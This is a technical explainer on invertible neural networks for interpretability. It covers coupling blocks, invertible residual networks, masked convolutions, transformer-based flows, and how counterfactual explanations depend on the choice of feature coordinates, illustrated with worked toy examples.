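# Invertible neural networks as interpretable models: what the constraint gives and what it costs

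## What is an invertible neural network, and why might it be easier to understand?

An invertible neural network (INN) is a neural network whose structure guarantees that its input can be computed from its features, the numbers it produces on the way to an answer. An ordinary image classifier, which takes a photograph and returns a label such as "flamingo", can produce the same features for many different images, so the features do not determine the image. An invertible classifier produces different features for every image, and running its layers in reverse recovers the image. Researchers first built such networks to model probability distributions and to save memory. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained models compute and why, hope to see what features stand for by turning them back into inputs.

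A neural network is a chain of layers, each performing a fairly simple operation on the numbers it receives. Several standard operations have no inverse. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative number with zero, so −1 and −5 both become 0. Max-pooling keeps the largest number in each small patch and discards the rest. AlexNet, a 2012 classifier used as the test case for much of the early work, reduces a colour image of 227 × 227 pixels, about 155,000 numbers, to 1,000 class scores.

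A classifier should lose some information about its input. The lighting in a photo of a flamingo, for example, doesn't change the correct label. But the features don't show what was lost. A late layer of AlexNet produces 4,096 numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether they still determine the bird's colour, or whether they describe the bird at all rather than the water behind it.

### Reconstructing the input of an ordinary network

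One way to find out is to search for an image that produces the given features. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step to minimise

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x),

where Φ₀ is the feature vector under study and Φ(x) the feature vector of the candidate image x. The first term measures the mismatch between the two. Since many images match about equally well, the second term has to choose among them: R(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural, with extreme pixel values or abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight. From AlexNet's convolutional layers, the earlier part of the network, the search returned nearly photographic copies that grew fuzzier with depth. From the last layers it returned loose arrangements of parts, including several copies of a flamingo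 at different positions and sizes.

The natural look of such a picture comes largely from the penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi varied the smoothness part of the penalty over a hundredfold range. Going from the strongest setting to the weakest reduced the average feature mismatch at the last layer from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the images then barely resembled photographs. The researchers chose the setting for each layer partly by eye, which is sensible for a visualisation, because they wanted images that a viewer could make sense of.

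Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a second network, a decoder, which they trained to predict images from their features. The preimage of an output at a chosen point of a network is the set of all inputs that produce that output. A decoder trained to minimise the average squared error over pixels learns to predict the mean of the natural images in the preimage, weighted by how common they are. The prediction is blurred where those images differ, so the blur shows which details the features leave undetermined. But the prediction also reflects what the decoder has learned about photographs in general. Dosovitskiy and Brox saw this with HOG, a hand-designed description of an image by the directions of its edges. They computed the HOG features from greyscale images, so the features held no colour, but the decoder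 still produced green grass and trees. It sometimes left a region grey and occasionally gave one the wrong colour. A viewer who saw only the successful pictures would wrongly conclude that HOG records colour.

The two methods also give different results for the same layers of AlexNet. The decoder's pictures preserve colour and the rough position of objects even at the last layer. The search's pictures are sharper but lose both at the higher layers. These results are compatible because the decoder produces a typical photograph with the given features, while the search produces some image, typical or not, whose features come close, so neither picture alone shows what the network kept.

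Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's own weights along with the decoder's, with reconstruction as the only goal, and could then recover the input almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer. That layer can evidently hold most of the information in the image, so much of what is missing from it in the ordinary AlexNet was discarded because the network was trained to classify.

AlexNet is old, but newer networks can have the same problem. Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, inverted several classifiers of handwritten digits, including two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with accuracies of 95.7% and 99.8%. For every digit, they found images that look like random noise but that the classifier assigned to that digit with a probability of at least 0.9. For simpler networks, they worked backwards layer by layer, and at each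 layer added a random vector from its null space, the set of directions in which the layer's input can change without affecting its output. Images recovered from a one-layer network still looked somewhat like digits, but those from networks with two or more layers did not. The experiment shows that the preimage of a class can contain many images that no person would put there, even when the classifier is highly accurate. However, recognizing handwritten digits is an easy task, and the experiment gives little evidence about how common such images are for larger models.

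### An invertible map and a readout

No classifier can be invertible from end to end, because many different photographs share a label such as "flamingo". *MintNet* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2019) therefore splits a classifier into two stages and calls it invertible when the first stage is. The first stage, a map T, turns the input x into features z = T(x). The second stage, called the readout, is usually linear and turns the features into class scores. When T is invertible, only the readout loses information.

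In a toy model with two input numbers, T turns x = (x₁, x₂) into z = (x₁, x₂ + x₁²). T leaves the first number unchanged, so it is easy to undo by subtracting that number's square from the second. The readout computes a logit, z₂ − 3, and answers "A" if it is positive and "B" if it is negative. A logit is the score a classifier gives a class before it turns scores into probabilities. For the input (1, 4), the features are (1, 5), the logit is 2 and the answer is A.

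The readout uses only z₂, so the inputs (0, 5), (1, 4) and (2, 1), which all have z₂ = 5, get the same logit, 2. So does every other point on the curve x₂ = 5 − x₁², which is the preimage of that logit. In the feature space, the space of all vectors z, the points with z₂ = 5 form a straight line, and the inverse of T bends it into the curve. The formula for the curve describes the whole preimage, whereas for AlexNet one could only sample a preimage and hope the sample was typical.

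The same inverse produces counterfactuals, which are changed versions of an input that make the model give a different output. For (1, 4), we can lower z₂ from 5 to 2, which changes the logit to −1 and the answer to B, then run T backwards to get (1, 1). This required no search and no assumption about what inputs normally look like. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) did this with images in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, shifting the features in the direction that changes the logit and inverting the result into a new picture.

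The word "invertible" is used for both injective and bijective maps. A map is injective if no two inputs share the same features. Squaring is not injective, since 3 and −3 both give 9. A map is bijective if, in addition, every feature vector comes from some input. The map that sends a number t to the pair (t, 0) is injective but not bijective, because no number maps to (1, 1). The difference matters when someone edits features. Suppose one changes (1, 0) to (1, 1) and maps back to an input by dropping the second number. The result is 1, whose features are (1, 0), so the edit is lost and the "counterfactual" is just the original input. This cannot happen with a bijective map. Song and colleagues reserve the word "invertible" for bijective networks. If such a network is continuous, it needs exactly as many features as input numbers.

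Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an injective network and a bijective one for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The injective network pads its input with zeros to make the layers wider. The bijective network keeps 150,528 numbers at every layer, as many as in the input (three colour values for each of 224 × 224 pixels). The readout then averages the features over image positions, applies a ReLU and projects the result onto 1,000 classes. Jacobsen and colleagues addressed the belief that deep networks classify well because they discard irrelevant detail little by little. Their networks were nearly as accurate as comparable ordinary ones without discarding anything before the readout, so good classification does not require gradual loss.

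Keeping information is easy, though, and doesn't explain how a model uses it. The identity map T(x) = x also keeps everything, and its features are just the pixels. The architecture provides a T complicated enough that a simple readout can separate the classes, along with an inverse that recovers the input from the features.

### Exact, faithful, understood

The reconstructions from AlexNet are post-hoc explanations, because a separate method computes them after training and adds its own assumptions, such as a smoothness penalty or what a decoder has learned about grass. An INN is open to inspection by design, because the model itself can be run backward to recover the input. Other researchers had already generated counterfactual images with separate generative networks. Sixt and colleagues say the main advantage of an INN over these is that it generates images with the exact inverse of the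 function it uses to classify them. Song and colleagues call invertible classifiers "arguably more interpretable" because one can trace a prediction back by inverting the features.

The "arguably" is warranted because the argument conflates three distinct things. The map is exact in that T⁻¹(T(x)) = x for every input, before and after training, apart from rounding errors. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes, and an exact inverse does not guarantee this. In the toy case, someone could vary z₁, invert each result and present the series of inputs as a picture of what drives the decision. Every inversion would be correct, but the explanation would be false because the readout does not use z₁. An explanation can also be faithful without an inverse, as with a page of images sorted by the logit that the model gave them.

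Whether people understand the model is a separate question that only an experiment with people can settle. Sixt and colleagues ran one with 240 participants, who had to say which attributes of some computer-generated animals a classifier relied on. Some participants saw counterfactuals from an INN, and others saw a plain grid of images sorted by logit. The counterfactuals helped with some attributes, but overall the two groups did about equally well. This is only one study on one artificial dataset, but it shows that an exact inverse doesn't guarantee that people will understand the model.

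### Where these networks came from

Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014) designed the invertible network in *NICE* to model the probability distribution of a set of images, rather than to make networks easier to explain. Their approach, now called normalizing flow, turns that distribution into a simple known one. If the map is invertible, the density of an image follows exactly from the density of its features and a correction for how much the map stretches space at that point. They noted that the network and its inverse form a "perfect auto-encoder pair", an encoder with a decoder that makes no mistakes. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, added layers that rescale numbers as well as shift them. Gomez and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, used the design to save memory. Training normally requires a computer to store the output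 of every layer, but with reversible layers it can recompute each output from the next one. Their network, RevNet, still contained some layers that lose information. Jacobsen and colleagues replaced those layers in i-RevNet, which made it possible to run a classifier backwards from the readout to the pixels. In the same year, Kingma and Dhariwal (2018), in *Glow*, returned to modelling images and added a learned, invertible mixing of channels, the parallel grids of numbers that make up an image or a layer's output. According to *Structured Output Learning with Conditional Generative Flows* (2019), Glow's changes significantly improved likelihood and the quality of generated images.

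An exact inverse leaves several questions open. These include how to build a powerful network from reversible steps alone, what the inverse can show about a single decision or about the part of the input that the readout drops, and whether the resulting pictures help anyone find a flaw in a model. It is also unclear why features should mean anything to a person merely because they are reversible. Some researchers train the network to model the whole input and not just the label, and others use an invertible network to explain a model that is not invertible. Each approach needs its own justification. Requiring invertibility also rules out some functions and lowers accuracy or adds computing time compared with an ordinary network, and the inverse can fail numerically.

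## How is a network built so that it can be run backwards?

A network is invertible if each of its layers is, because the layers can be undone one at a time, from last to first. The designer therefore needs layers that are easy to undo but still complicated enough to learn from data. Multiplying the input by an invertible square matrix is easy to undo, but a chain of matrix multiplications is equivalent to a single one, which is too simple to tell flamingos from herons. The layers also need some nonlinear operation, and the usual ones, such as the ReLU, lose information.

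### Coupling blocks

The most common solution is the coupling block, a layer that leaves one half of its input unchanged and alters the other half by an amount computed from the first. In the additive version, which Dinh and colleagues introduced with NICE, the input splits into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and the block computes

z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ + m(x₁),

where m can be a whole neural network. The inverse is

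x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₂ − m(z₁).

The toy model's map T is such a block, with m(x₁) = x₁². If m(x₁) = −x₁² instead, the block is z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ − x₁², and it sends (2, 1) to (2, −3). To go back, we square the 2 in the first position and add the result, 4, to −3, which recovers 1.

The inverse pass works even though m has no inverse in this example, because it never has to work out x₁ from m(x₁). The output still contains x₁, so we can compute m(x₁) again and subtract it from the second number to recover x₂. The inputs (2, 1) and (−2, 1) both give −3 as the second number of the output, but the first numbers are different, 2 and −2.

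Dinh and colleagues therefore require only that m take in one half and return as many numbers as the other half has. It can contain ReLUs, and its hidden layers can be wider than its input. In their network for handwritten digits, m had five hidden layers of 1,000 units each, although half an image had only 392 pixels. Undoing the block takes as much computation as running it. The idea is older than deep learning. Jacobsen and colleagues point out its similarity to Feistel ciphers, which encrypt one half of a message using a function of the other half, so decryption works even if that function has no inverse.

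A single block leaves half of the input unchanged, so the next block changes the other half. If the second block adds |z₂| to the first number, it turns (2, −3) into (5, −3). To run the network backwards, we compute 5 − 3 = 2, then −3 + 4 = 1, which recovers the original (2, 1).

Two blocks change every number, but they don't let every number influence every other. After two blocks, a number in the second half has been influenced by the first half but not by the other numbers in the second. A third block adds that influence by updating the second half using the first, which by then contains information about all of the second. Dinh and colleagues conclude that full mixing takes at least three blocks, and they generally used four.

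The designer also has to decide which numbers go in which half. Dinh and colleagues separated the odd-numbered pixels from the even-numbered ones. *Density estimation using Real NVP* alternates between a checkerboard pattern of pixels and a division by channel. These choices are rules of thumb, and Song and colleagues object that the network's performance is sensitive to them.

### Scaling, and the change of volume

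The additive block can only shift numbers. The affine coupling block of *Density estimation using Real NVP* also rescales them:

z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁).

Here s and t are two neural networks, one for the scale and one for the shift, and the multiplication applies to each number separately. The exponential is always positive, so the block never multiplies by zero and one can always divide again:

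x₂ = (z₂ − t(z₁)) · exp(−s(z₁)).

If the scale factor for x₁ = 2 is 3 and the shift is −4, the block maps (2, 1) to (2, −1), and the inverse recovers x₂ = (−1 + 4)/3 = 1. As with m, running the block backwards doesn't require inverting s or t.

An affine block can change volume, unlike an additive block. The Jacobian of a map at a point is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the map scales the volume of a tiny region around that point. For the additive example at (2, 1), the rows of the Jacobian are (1, 0) and (−4, 1), so the determinant is 1 · 1 − 0 · (−4) = 1. The block turns a tiny square into a slanted parallelogram of the same area. In the affine example, the second row ends in 3 instead of 1, so the determinant is 3 and the area triples.

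Both tables are triangular, meaning that all entries above the diagonal are zero, so the determinant of each is the product of its diagonal entries. For an affine block, this is exp(Σⱼ sⱼ(x₁)), the exponential of the sum of the outputs of s. The entry below the diagonal depends on how s and t change with x₁ and could be very complicated, but it doesn't affect the determinant.

In a normalizing flow, the determinant supplies the correction for stretching in the density of an input x:

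log p(x) = log p_Z(T(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where p_Z is the simple distribution chosen for the features and J the Jacobian of T. For an unrestricted map on D numbers, computing the determinant takes on the order of D³ operations, and for a triangular one it takes D. A classifier that learns only from labels can do without the determinant and needs only the inverse. Additive blocks never change volume, and neither does any stack of them, so Dinh and colleagues added a last layer that multiplies each feature by a learned constant.

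### Residual layers

Coupling blocks are easy to invert because each step leaves half of the numbers unchanged. A layer of an ordinary residual network (ResNet), a standard type of image classifier, can change all of them. It computes y = x + g(x), where g depends on all of x. This formula resembles additive coupling, but it can't be inverted the same way, because subtracting g(x) from y requires already knowing x. The layer may also have no inverse. If g(x) = −x, for example, every input maps to 0.

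Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues proved in *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) that a residual layer, which outputs x + g(x), is invertible if the Lipschitz constant of g is below 1. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two points. If two different inputs x and x′ had the same output, g(x) and g(x′) would have to be as far apart as x and x′. This can't happen when the constant is below 1, because g then always brings points closer together.

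Behrmann and colleagues find the input by repeated substitution. They rewrite the layer as x = y − g(x), start with the guess x = y, and put each guess into the right-hand side to get the next. For example, if g(x) = x/2, the Lipschitz constant is 0.5 and the input 2 gives y = 3. The successive guesses are 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and 2.0625, and the error halves each time. In general, each round multiplies the error by at most the Lipschitz constant, so the guesses converge from any starting point, and faster when the constant is smaller. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) reports that 10 to 20 rounds usually make the error small.

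Training has to keep the constant below 1. In the resulting network, called i-ResNet, g is a chain of convolutions (layers that compute each output pixel from a small patch of the input) and activation functions such as ReLU or tanh. These activation functions never stretch distances, so the constant stays below 1 if every convolution shrinks them. During training, Behrmann and colleagues estimate each convolution's largest stretch factor and scale its weights down whenever the estimate exceeds a limit they set below 1. The estimate can be too low, so they check the finished network with an exact calculation.

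The layer x + g(x) is invertible whenever g has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, but this condition is not necessary. With g(x) = 5x, the layer multiplies its input by 6, which is easy to undo, but the condition excludes it. The condition does guarantee that the layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 1 + L and its inverse by at most 1/(1 − L). For L = 0.9, these limits are 1.9 and 10. The design of coupling blocks does not guarantee such limits. However, the Jacobian of a residual layer is not triangular, so an i-ResNet used as a normalizing flow has to approximate the Jacobian's determinant with the first few terms of an infinite series.

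### Continuous-time flows

A residual layer moves its input by one finite step. A continuous-time flow replaces the steps with a smooth motion. The neural network gives a velocity v for every position and time, and the input travels according to

dx/dt = v(x(t), t).

The starting position is the input, and the position at a fixed final time is the feature vector. Running time backwards from the features recovers the input. If v has a finite Lipschitz constant, the equation allows only one path through any point, so two paths cannot merge.

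A flow can invert the case that failed above for a residual layer. With g(x) = −x, the residual layer sends every input to 0 in a single step. With the velocity v(x) = −x, a point moves towards 0 but slows as it approaches, and after one unit of time it is at about 0.37 of its starting value. Dividing by that factor recovers the start. The velocity's Lipschitz constant is 1, which would be too large for a residual layer, but a flow only needs the constant to be finite.

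A computer cannot follow the motion exactly, so a numerical solver divides it into many small steps and adjusts their size as it runs. Smaller steps make the calculation more accurate but slower in both directions. The amount of computation isn't fixed in advance, as it is in a network with a set number of layers. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) describes continuous flows as a boundary case between networks with a finite number of invertible layers and image generators that work by many small updates.

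### Masked convolutions

Song and colleagues' MintNet keeps the triangular Jacobian but doesn't divide the input into halves. Each layer puts the input numbers in an order, and each output depends only on the input at its own place and on earlier ones. For example, the layer z₁ = 2x₁, z₂ = 3x₂ + x₁² sends (2, 1) to (4, 7). To run it backwards, we solve the first equation to get x₁ = 4/2 = 2, then use that value in the second to get x₂ = (7 − 2²)/3 = 1. The method works for any number of inputs, provided that each output strictly increases with its own input while the earlier ones stay fixed.

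For images, Song and colleagues produce this structure by masking, which sets to zero every convolution weight that would connect an output pixel to pixels later in the order. One of their layers sends the input through three masked convolutions, with increasing activation functions between them, and adds the input multiplied by a positive number. They also adjust the signs of some weights so that the convolutions never lower an output when the corresponding input rises. The added term then guarantees a minimum slope, so every output value corresponds to exactly one input value.

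Solving for the numbers one at a time is slow, because even a small picture has many of them. One from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Song and colleagues instead guess all the numbers at once, run the layer forwards, and correct every guess in parallel by dividing the remaining error by the slope. On all three datasets they tried, the error levelled off within 120 rounds. The guarantee is weaker than for i-ResNet, because the proof of convergence applies only if the first guess is close to the solution. For handwritten digits, they chose a step size outside the range their proof covers, because it worked better.

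In a masked layer, the first pixel never receives information from the last. MintNet therefore pairs each layer with another that uses the opposite pixel order, so that information can pass in both directions.

| Design | How one computes the inverse | How features mix within a layer | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling block | By formula, at the cost of a forward pass | One half influences the other | Exact |
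| i-ResNet | By repeated substitution, from any first guess | All influence all, but g must shrink distances | Approximate |
| MintNet | By repeated correction, from a close first guess | Earlier numbers influence later ones | Exact |
| Continuous-time flow | By running a solver backwards in time | All influence all, with a finite Lipschitz constant | Approximate |

None of the designs both lets every layer mix its inputs freely and has an inverse given by a simple formula. In practice, the simple formula has often mattered more. In *VINA*, Shekhar, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compared coupling networks with i-ResNets on inverse problems, which involve inferring causes from measurements, and found the coupling networks more efficient.

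### Replacing the operations that lose information

An image classifier has to combine information from distant parts of the picture. Ordinary networks do this by shrinking the picture as it passes through the layers, using either max-pooling or strides, which means computing a convolution only at every second position. Both normally discard some of the numbers permanently.

Invertible networks rearrange the pixels instead. They divide the image into squares of 2 × 2 pixels and move the four values of each square into four separate channels. For example, a 4 × 4 grid with one channel becomes a 2 × 2 grid with four channels. Halving the height and width lets the next convolution cover twice the distance in each direction. The operation keeps all 16 numbers, so moving them back undoes it.

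*Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks* (Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues, 2019) uses a wavelet transform for the same purpose. The simplest kind, the Haar transform, replaces the four values of a square with their average and three differences. If a square has 9 and 7 in the top row and 5 and 3 in the bottom row, max-pooling would keep only the 9. The Haar transform gives the average 6, a left–right difference of 1, a top–bottom difference of 2 and a diagonal difference of 0. The top left value is the sum of all four, 6 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 9, and the other three values come from the same sum with some signs reversed. The averages form a smaller version of the image, and the differences hold the detail that average-pooling would discard.

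Rearrangement also makes it possible to split a colour image evenly for the first coupling block. The image starts with three channels, which can't be divided into two equal groups, but one round of either method turns them into twelve. Zhuang and colleagues built a 110-layer network this way, and the distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction from the last block was on the order of 10⁻⁶.

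The choice of activation function affects invertibility only on the main path, which carries the features from layer to layer. A ReLU is harmless inside m, s or t, and also inside g as long as g obeys its Lipschitz limit. On the main path, a ReLU would give different inputs the same output. A function that divides negative numbers by ten and leaves the others unchanged could replace it, since it never gives two numbers the same value and can output any number. The tanh function meets only the first of these conditions. Its outputs all lie between −1 and 1, so a layer ending in tanh would be injective but not bijective, because no input would produce a feature with the value 2. Dinh and colleagues considered a network of triangular weight matrices and bijective activation functions, and judged that it would constrain the design too much.

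An invertible network can still use batch normalization, a common step that rescales each channel by its mean and variance. Storing the mean and variance makes the step reversible by ordinary arithmetic, as long as the learned scale is not zero.

### Why the width stays the same

Unlike an ordinary network, a bijective one cannot narrow from layer to layer. A matrix that turns three numbers into two always maps some different inputs to the same output, because the input can change in some direction without affecting the output. A matrix that turns two numbers into three can keep all inputs distinct, but its outputs fill only a plane in three-dimensional space, so it is at best injective. Continuous bijections also need equal input and output dimensions, even when they are nonlinear. Discontinuous maps can avoid this restriction. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives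 0.1324, from which both numbers can be recovered, but such a map jumps constantly and has no gradient to train with.

The bijective i-RevNet therefore has to carry all 150,528 numbers of its input to the last layer, whether or not they help identify the object. The first rearrangement turns them into a 112 × 112 grid with 12 channels, and four more reduce the grid to 7 × 7. Each of the two halves then has 1,536 channels, so the total is still 2 × 1,536 × 7 × 7 = 150,528.

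The network can stop processing some of the numbers early. *Density estimation using Real NVP* sets aside half of the remaining numbers at regular intervals, passes only the other half to further blocks, and joins all the parts at the end. The total count stays the same, but the later blocks have less to compute. The numbers set aside early describe finer, more local detail.

Permanently discarding some of the features makes exact inversion impossible. *Tackling Ill-posedness of Reversible Image Conversion with Well-posed Invertible Network* (Huang and Huang, 2025) describes this problem in software that shrinks an image and later restores it to full size. An invertible network turns the large image into a small one plus a set of remaining features. The software keeps only the small image and fills in the missing features with random numbers when it restores the large one. The result resembles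 the original, but with some distortion of colour and detail.

Widening is easier. Huang and Huang state that one can recover n input numbers from a matrix's m output numbers only if m is at least n and the matrix has n independent columns. Jacobsen and colleagues widened their injective i-RevNet by rearranging the image into a 56 × 56 grid with 48 channels, then appending 48 channels of zeros. Every later layer holds 301,056 numbers, twice as many as the image. To run the network backwards, one undoes the blocks and drops the extra channels, which return to zero for any features that came from an image. The extra channels give the blocks more numbers to compute with, but edited features may not correspond to any image.

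### Transformer-based flows

Since late 2024, researchers have built large normalizing flows from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Self-attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of the input, has no simple inverse. One approach is to treat it as the g of a residual layer and limit its Lipschitz constant, as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proposed. The recent designs avoid the problem as a coupling block does. The transformer only computes shifts and scales, so it needs no inverse. In an early version, *Transformer Neural Autoregressive Flows*, Patacchiola, Shysheya and colleagues (2024) treated each input number as a token, the unit on which a transformer operates.

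Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, cut the image into square patches instead and arranged them in a sequence. In their design, TarFlow, each block leaves the first patch unchanged and transforms every later patch xᵢ into

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) · exp(−αᵢ),

where the transformer computes the shift μᵢ and the log-scale αᵢ from the patches before xᵢ. A mask on the attention keeps out xᵢ itself and everything after it. The inverse is

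xᵢ = zᵢ · exp(αᵢ) + μᵢ.

The next block processes the patches in reverse order, so information can flow both ways. The transformer can have any depth and width, regardless of the image size. A coupling block is a special case of this scheme that leaves the first half unchanged and computes every shift and scale in the second half from the first half alone. *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) explains this relationship for autoregressive flows in general, in which each number depends on those before it.

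Running the network backwards takes much longer than running it forwards. Going forwards, all the patches are available, so the transformer can compute every shift and scale in parallel. Going backwards, it has to recover the patches in order, because it needs the first four to compute the shift for the fifth. Larger patches reduce the number of steps. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, but with patches of 4 × 4 pixels, the inverse of a block takes only 256 steps. However, the numbers within a patch do not influence one another in that block.

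Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found signs that a TarFlow with eight equal blocks did most of its useful computation in the few blocks nearest the features. Their model, *STARFlow*, therefore has one deep block at that end and a few shallow blocks, of two transformer layers each, at the image end. When the model generates pictures from text, only the deep block receives the caption. The caption does not have to pass through reversible layers. *NF-VLA* (2026), which applies flows to robot control, notes that the map must be invertible only in the data, with the additional information held fixed, so any network can encode that information.

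The basic structure has changed little since. *STARFlow-V* (2025) extends it to video, and *STARFlow2* (2026) combines flows with language models to handle text and images together. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (2026) again stacks causal transformer blocks and reorders the tokens between them. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) calls TarFlow the state of the art among flow architectures for sample quality and scaling.

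STARFlow also departs from the equal-dimension rule, because it works on compressed features instead of pixels. A separate autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore images, first reduces a 256 × 256 picture to a 32 × 32 grid of these features. Gu and colleagues then add random noise to the features. The flow is exactly invertible, but it starts from these noisy features, so running it backwards recovers them and not the picture. An ordinary trained decoder then turns them into a picture. This matters for explanations because, as with the decoders for AlexNet, some of what a viewer sees may come from the decoder's training and not from the features.

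## How does an invertible classifier explain its own decisions?

When an invertible classifier has a linear readout, its logit has the form

f(x) = w·T(x) + b,

where T is the invertible map, w contains one weight for each feature, and b is a constant. The product w·z means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. With two classes, a positive logit again means A and a negative one B, so the decision boundary consists of all inputs with f(x) = 0.

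A formula describes every input on an invertible classifier's decision boundary, whereas for an ordinary network one has to search for such inputs. In the feature space, the boundary is the flat surface w·z + b = 0, and the inverse of T maps each point on that surface to an input on the boundary. This covers the whole boundary, since the features of every boundary input lie on the surface.

The coupling block from the previous section sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂ − x₁²). If the logit is the second feature, f = z₂, then w = (0, 1) and b = 0. The boundary is the straight line z₂ = 0 in the feature space and the parabola x₂ = x₁² in the input space. The input (2, 1) lies below the parabola. Its features are (2, −3), so its logit is −3 and the classifier answers B.

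With more than two classes, each class k has its own weights wₖ and constant bₖ, and classes i and j tie where (wᵢ − wⱼ)·z + bᵢ − bⱼ = 0. That surface is also flat, though a third class may score higher than both on parts of it. All of this requires a linear readout, but i-RevNet applies a ReLU before its last step, so its boundary can have creases even in the feature space.

### Counterfactuals and isofactuals

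Adding a multiple of w to the features changes the logit by a known amount:

w·(z + αw) + b = f(x) + α|w|²,

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. The counterfactual is therefore x′ = T⁻¹(z + αw), and anyone who wants a particular logit can solve for α. Setting α = −f(x)/|w|² gives a logit of zero. The resulting feature vector is the projection of z onto the boundary, which is the closest boundary point in the feature space, at a distance of |f(x)|/|w|. A slightly longer step changes the answer.

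For (2, 1), α is 3. The step moves the features from (2, −3) to (2, 0), and the inverse gives the input (2, 4). The explanation is then "the answer is B because x₂ is 3 too low". If T is bijective, the classifier is certain to give the planned logit for (2, 4).

But the boundary point closest to (2, 1) in the input space is about (1.17, 1.36), which is only 0.91 away, while (2, 4) is 3 away. T bends the space, so it doesn't preserve distances. Even with a formula for the boundary, finding the closest point to a given input still requires solving an equation or searching.

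Isofactuals are changed inputs with the same output. They come from adding a vector v at right angles to w to the features, which leaves the logit unchanged because w·v = 0. In the example, such a step changes only z₁, and the inputs (2, 1), (1, −2), (0, −3) and (3, 6) all have a logit of −3. Sixt and colleagues make isofactual images this way. A network for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 features and so 3,071 independent directions at right angles to w, and someone has to choose which to show. One option is to pick the directions in which the features of real images vary most, after removing the features' component along w.

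A feature that changes in an isofactual can still affect the logit. Going from (2, 1) to (3, 6) leaves the logit at −3, but changing x₁ alone gives (3, 1), whose logit is −8. In the isofactual, the higher x₂ compensates for the higher x₁. Likewise, if a bird's colour changes along a series of isofactual pictures, the classifier may ignore colour, or another change in the pictures may offset it.

### The same classifier with different features

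We can replace the features (x₁, z₂) with (x₁ + z₂, z₂). This map is also invertible, because subtracting the second feature from the first recovers x₁, and adding x₁² to z₂ then recovers x₂. The readout still takes the second feature, so every input gets the same logit as before. The classifier is therefore unchanged, including its boundary and the sets of inputs that share a logit.

The counterfactual, however, is different. The input (2, 1) now has the features (−1, −3), and projecting them onto the boundary gives (−1, 0). Mapping these back to the input space gives x₁ = −1 − 0 = −1 and x₂ = 0 + (−1)² = 1, so the counterfactual is (−1, 1) instead of (2, 4). The explanation has changed from "x₂ is too low" to "x₁ is too high". Both counterfactuals lie on the boundary at a distance of 3 from the input, and nothing in the classifier's behaviour gives a reason to prefer one over the other.

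The same is true of any invertible classifier, because one can multiply its features by an invertible matrix M and adjust the readout to compensate. Measured in the original features, the counterfactual step then points along (MᵀM)⁻¹w instead of w. Choosing M appropriately can make it point in any direction that raises the logit. So for a single input, every point on the boundary is the counterfactual for some choice of features. With the features (x₁ + 0.278z₂, z₂), for instance, the counterfactual for (2, 1) is the closest boundary point. But for its mirror image (−2, 1), the counterfactual is about (−2.83, 8.03), which is 7.1 away, although another boundary point is only 0.91 away. Rotating the features doesn't change the step, because MᵀM is then the identity matrix.

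The classifier alone therefore determines the boundary, while the counterfactual also depends on the coordinates in which one takes the step. Training on labels alone does not determine which of the two sets of features above the network learns, because both give every input the same logit and hence the same training error. Identifiability theory studies whether other kinds of training determine the features.

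### Projections of moons and digits

Zhuang and colleagues define the explanation of a decision as the difference x − x_p, where x is the input and x_p is the input that corresponds to its projection. In the example above, this is (2, 1) − (2, 4) = (0, −3).

They first drew the boundary between two classes of points arranged in interlocking half-circles, a standard test known as two moons. When they trained the network on 1% of the data, the boundary followed the moons only roughly. With all of the data, it followed them closely, and the gap between the classes in the feature space was wider. In two dimensions, testing a fine grid of points would produce the same picture for an ordinary classifier. The formula is more useful when there are more inputs and a grid would need too many points, although the whole boundary can't be drawn in that case either.

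To measure how much each input number matters, Zhuang and colleagues approximate the classifier by a linear function around x_p. The importance of input number i is

|∂f/∂xᵢ(x_p) · (xᵢ − x_p,ᵢ)|,

the slope of the logit at the boundary multiplied by how far that number is from its boundary value. They tested this on artificial data with ten input numbers, of which only three carried information about the class. The measure picked out the right three, with values similar to those from a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

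The measure also depends on the coordinates. For (2, 1) and the original features, the slopes at (2, 4) are −4 and 1 and the differences are 0 and −3, so the importances are 0 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. With the mixed features, the slopes at (−1, 1) are 2 and 1 and the differences are 3 and 0, so the importances are 6 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, the opposite conclusion about the same classifier. The linear approximation at (−1, 1) also predicts a logit of 6 for (2, 1), but the true value is −3, because the approximation is reliable only close to x_p. The test with ten input numbers was easier in this respect, because seven of the numbers were irrelevant to the class.

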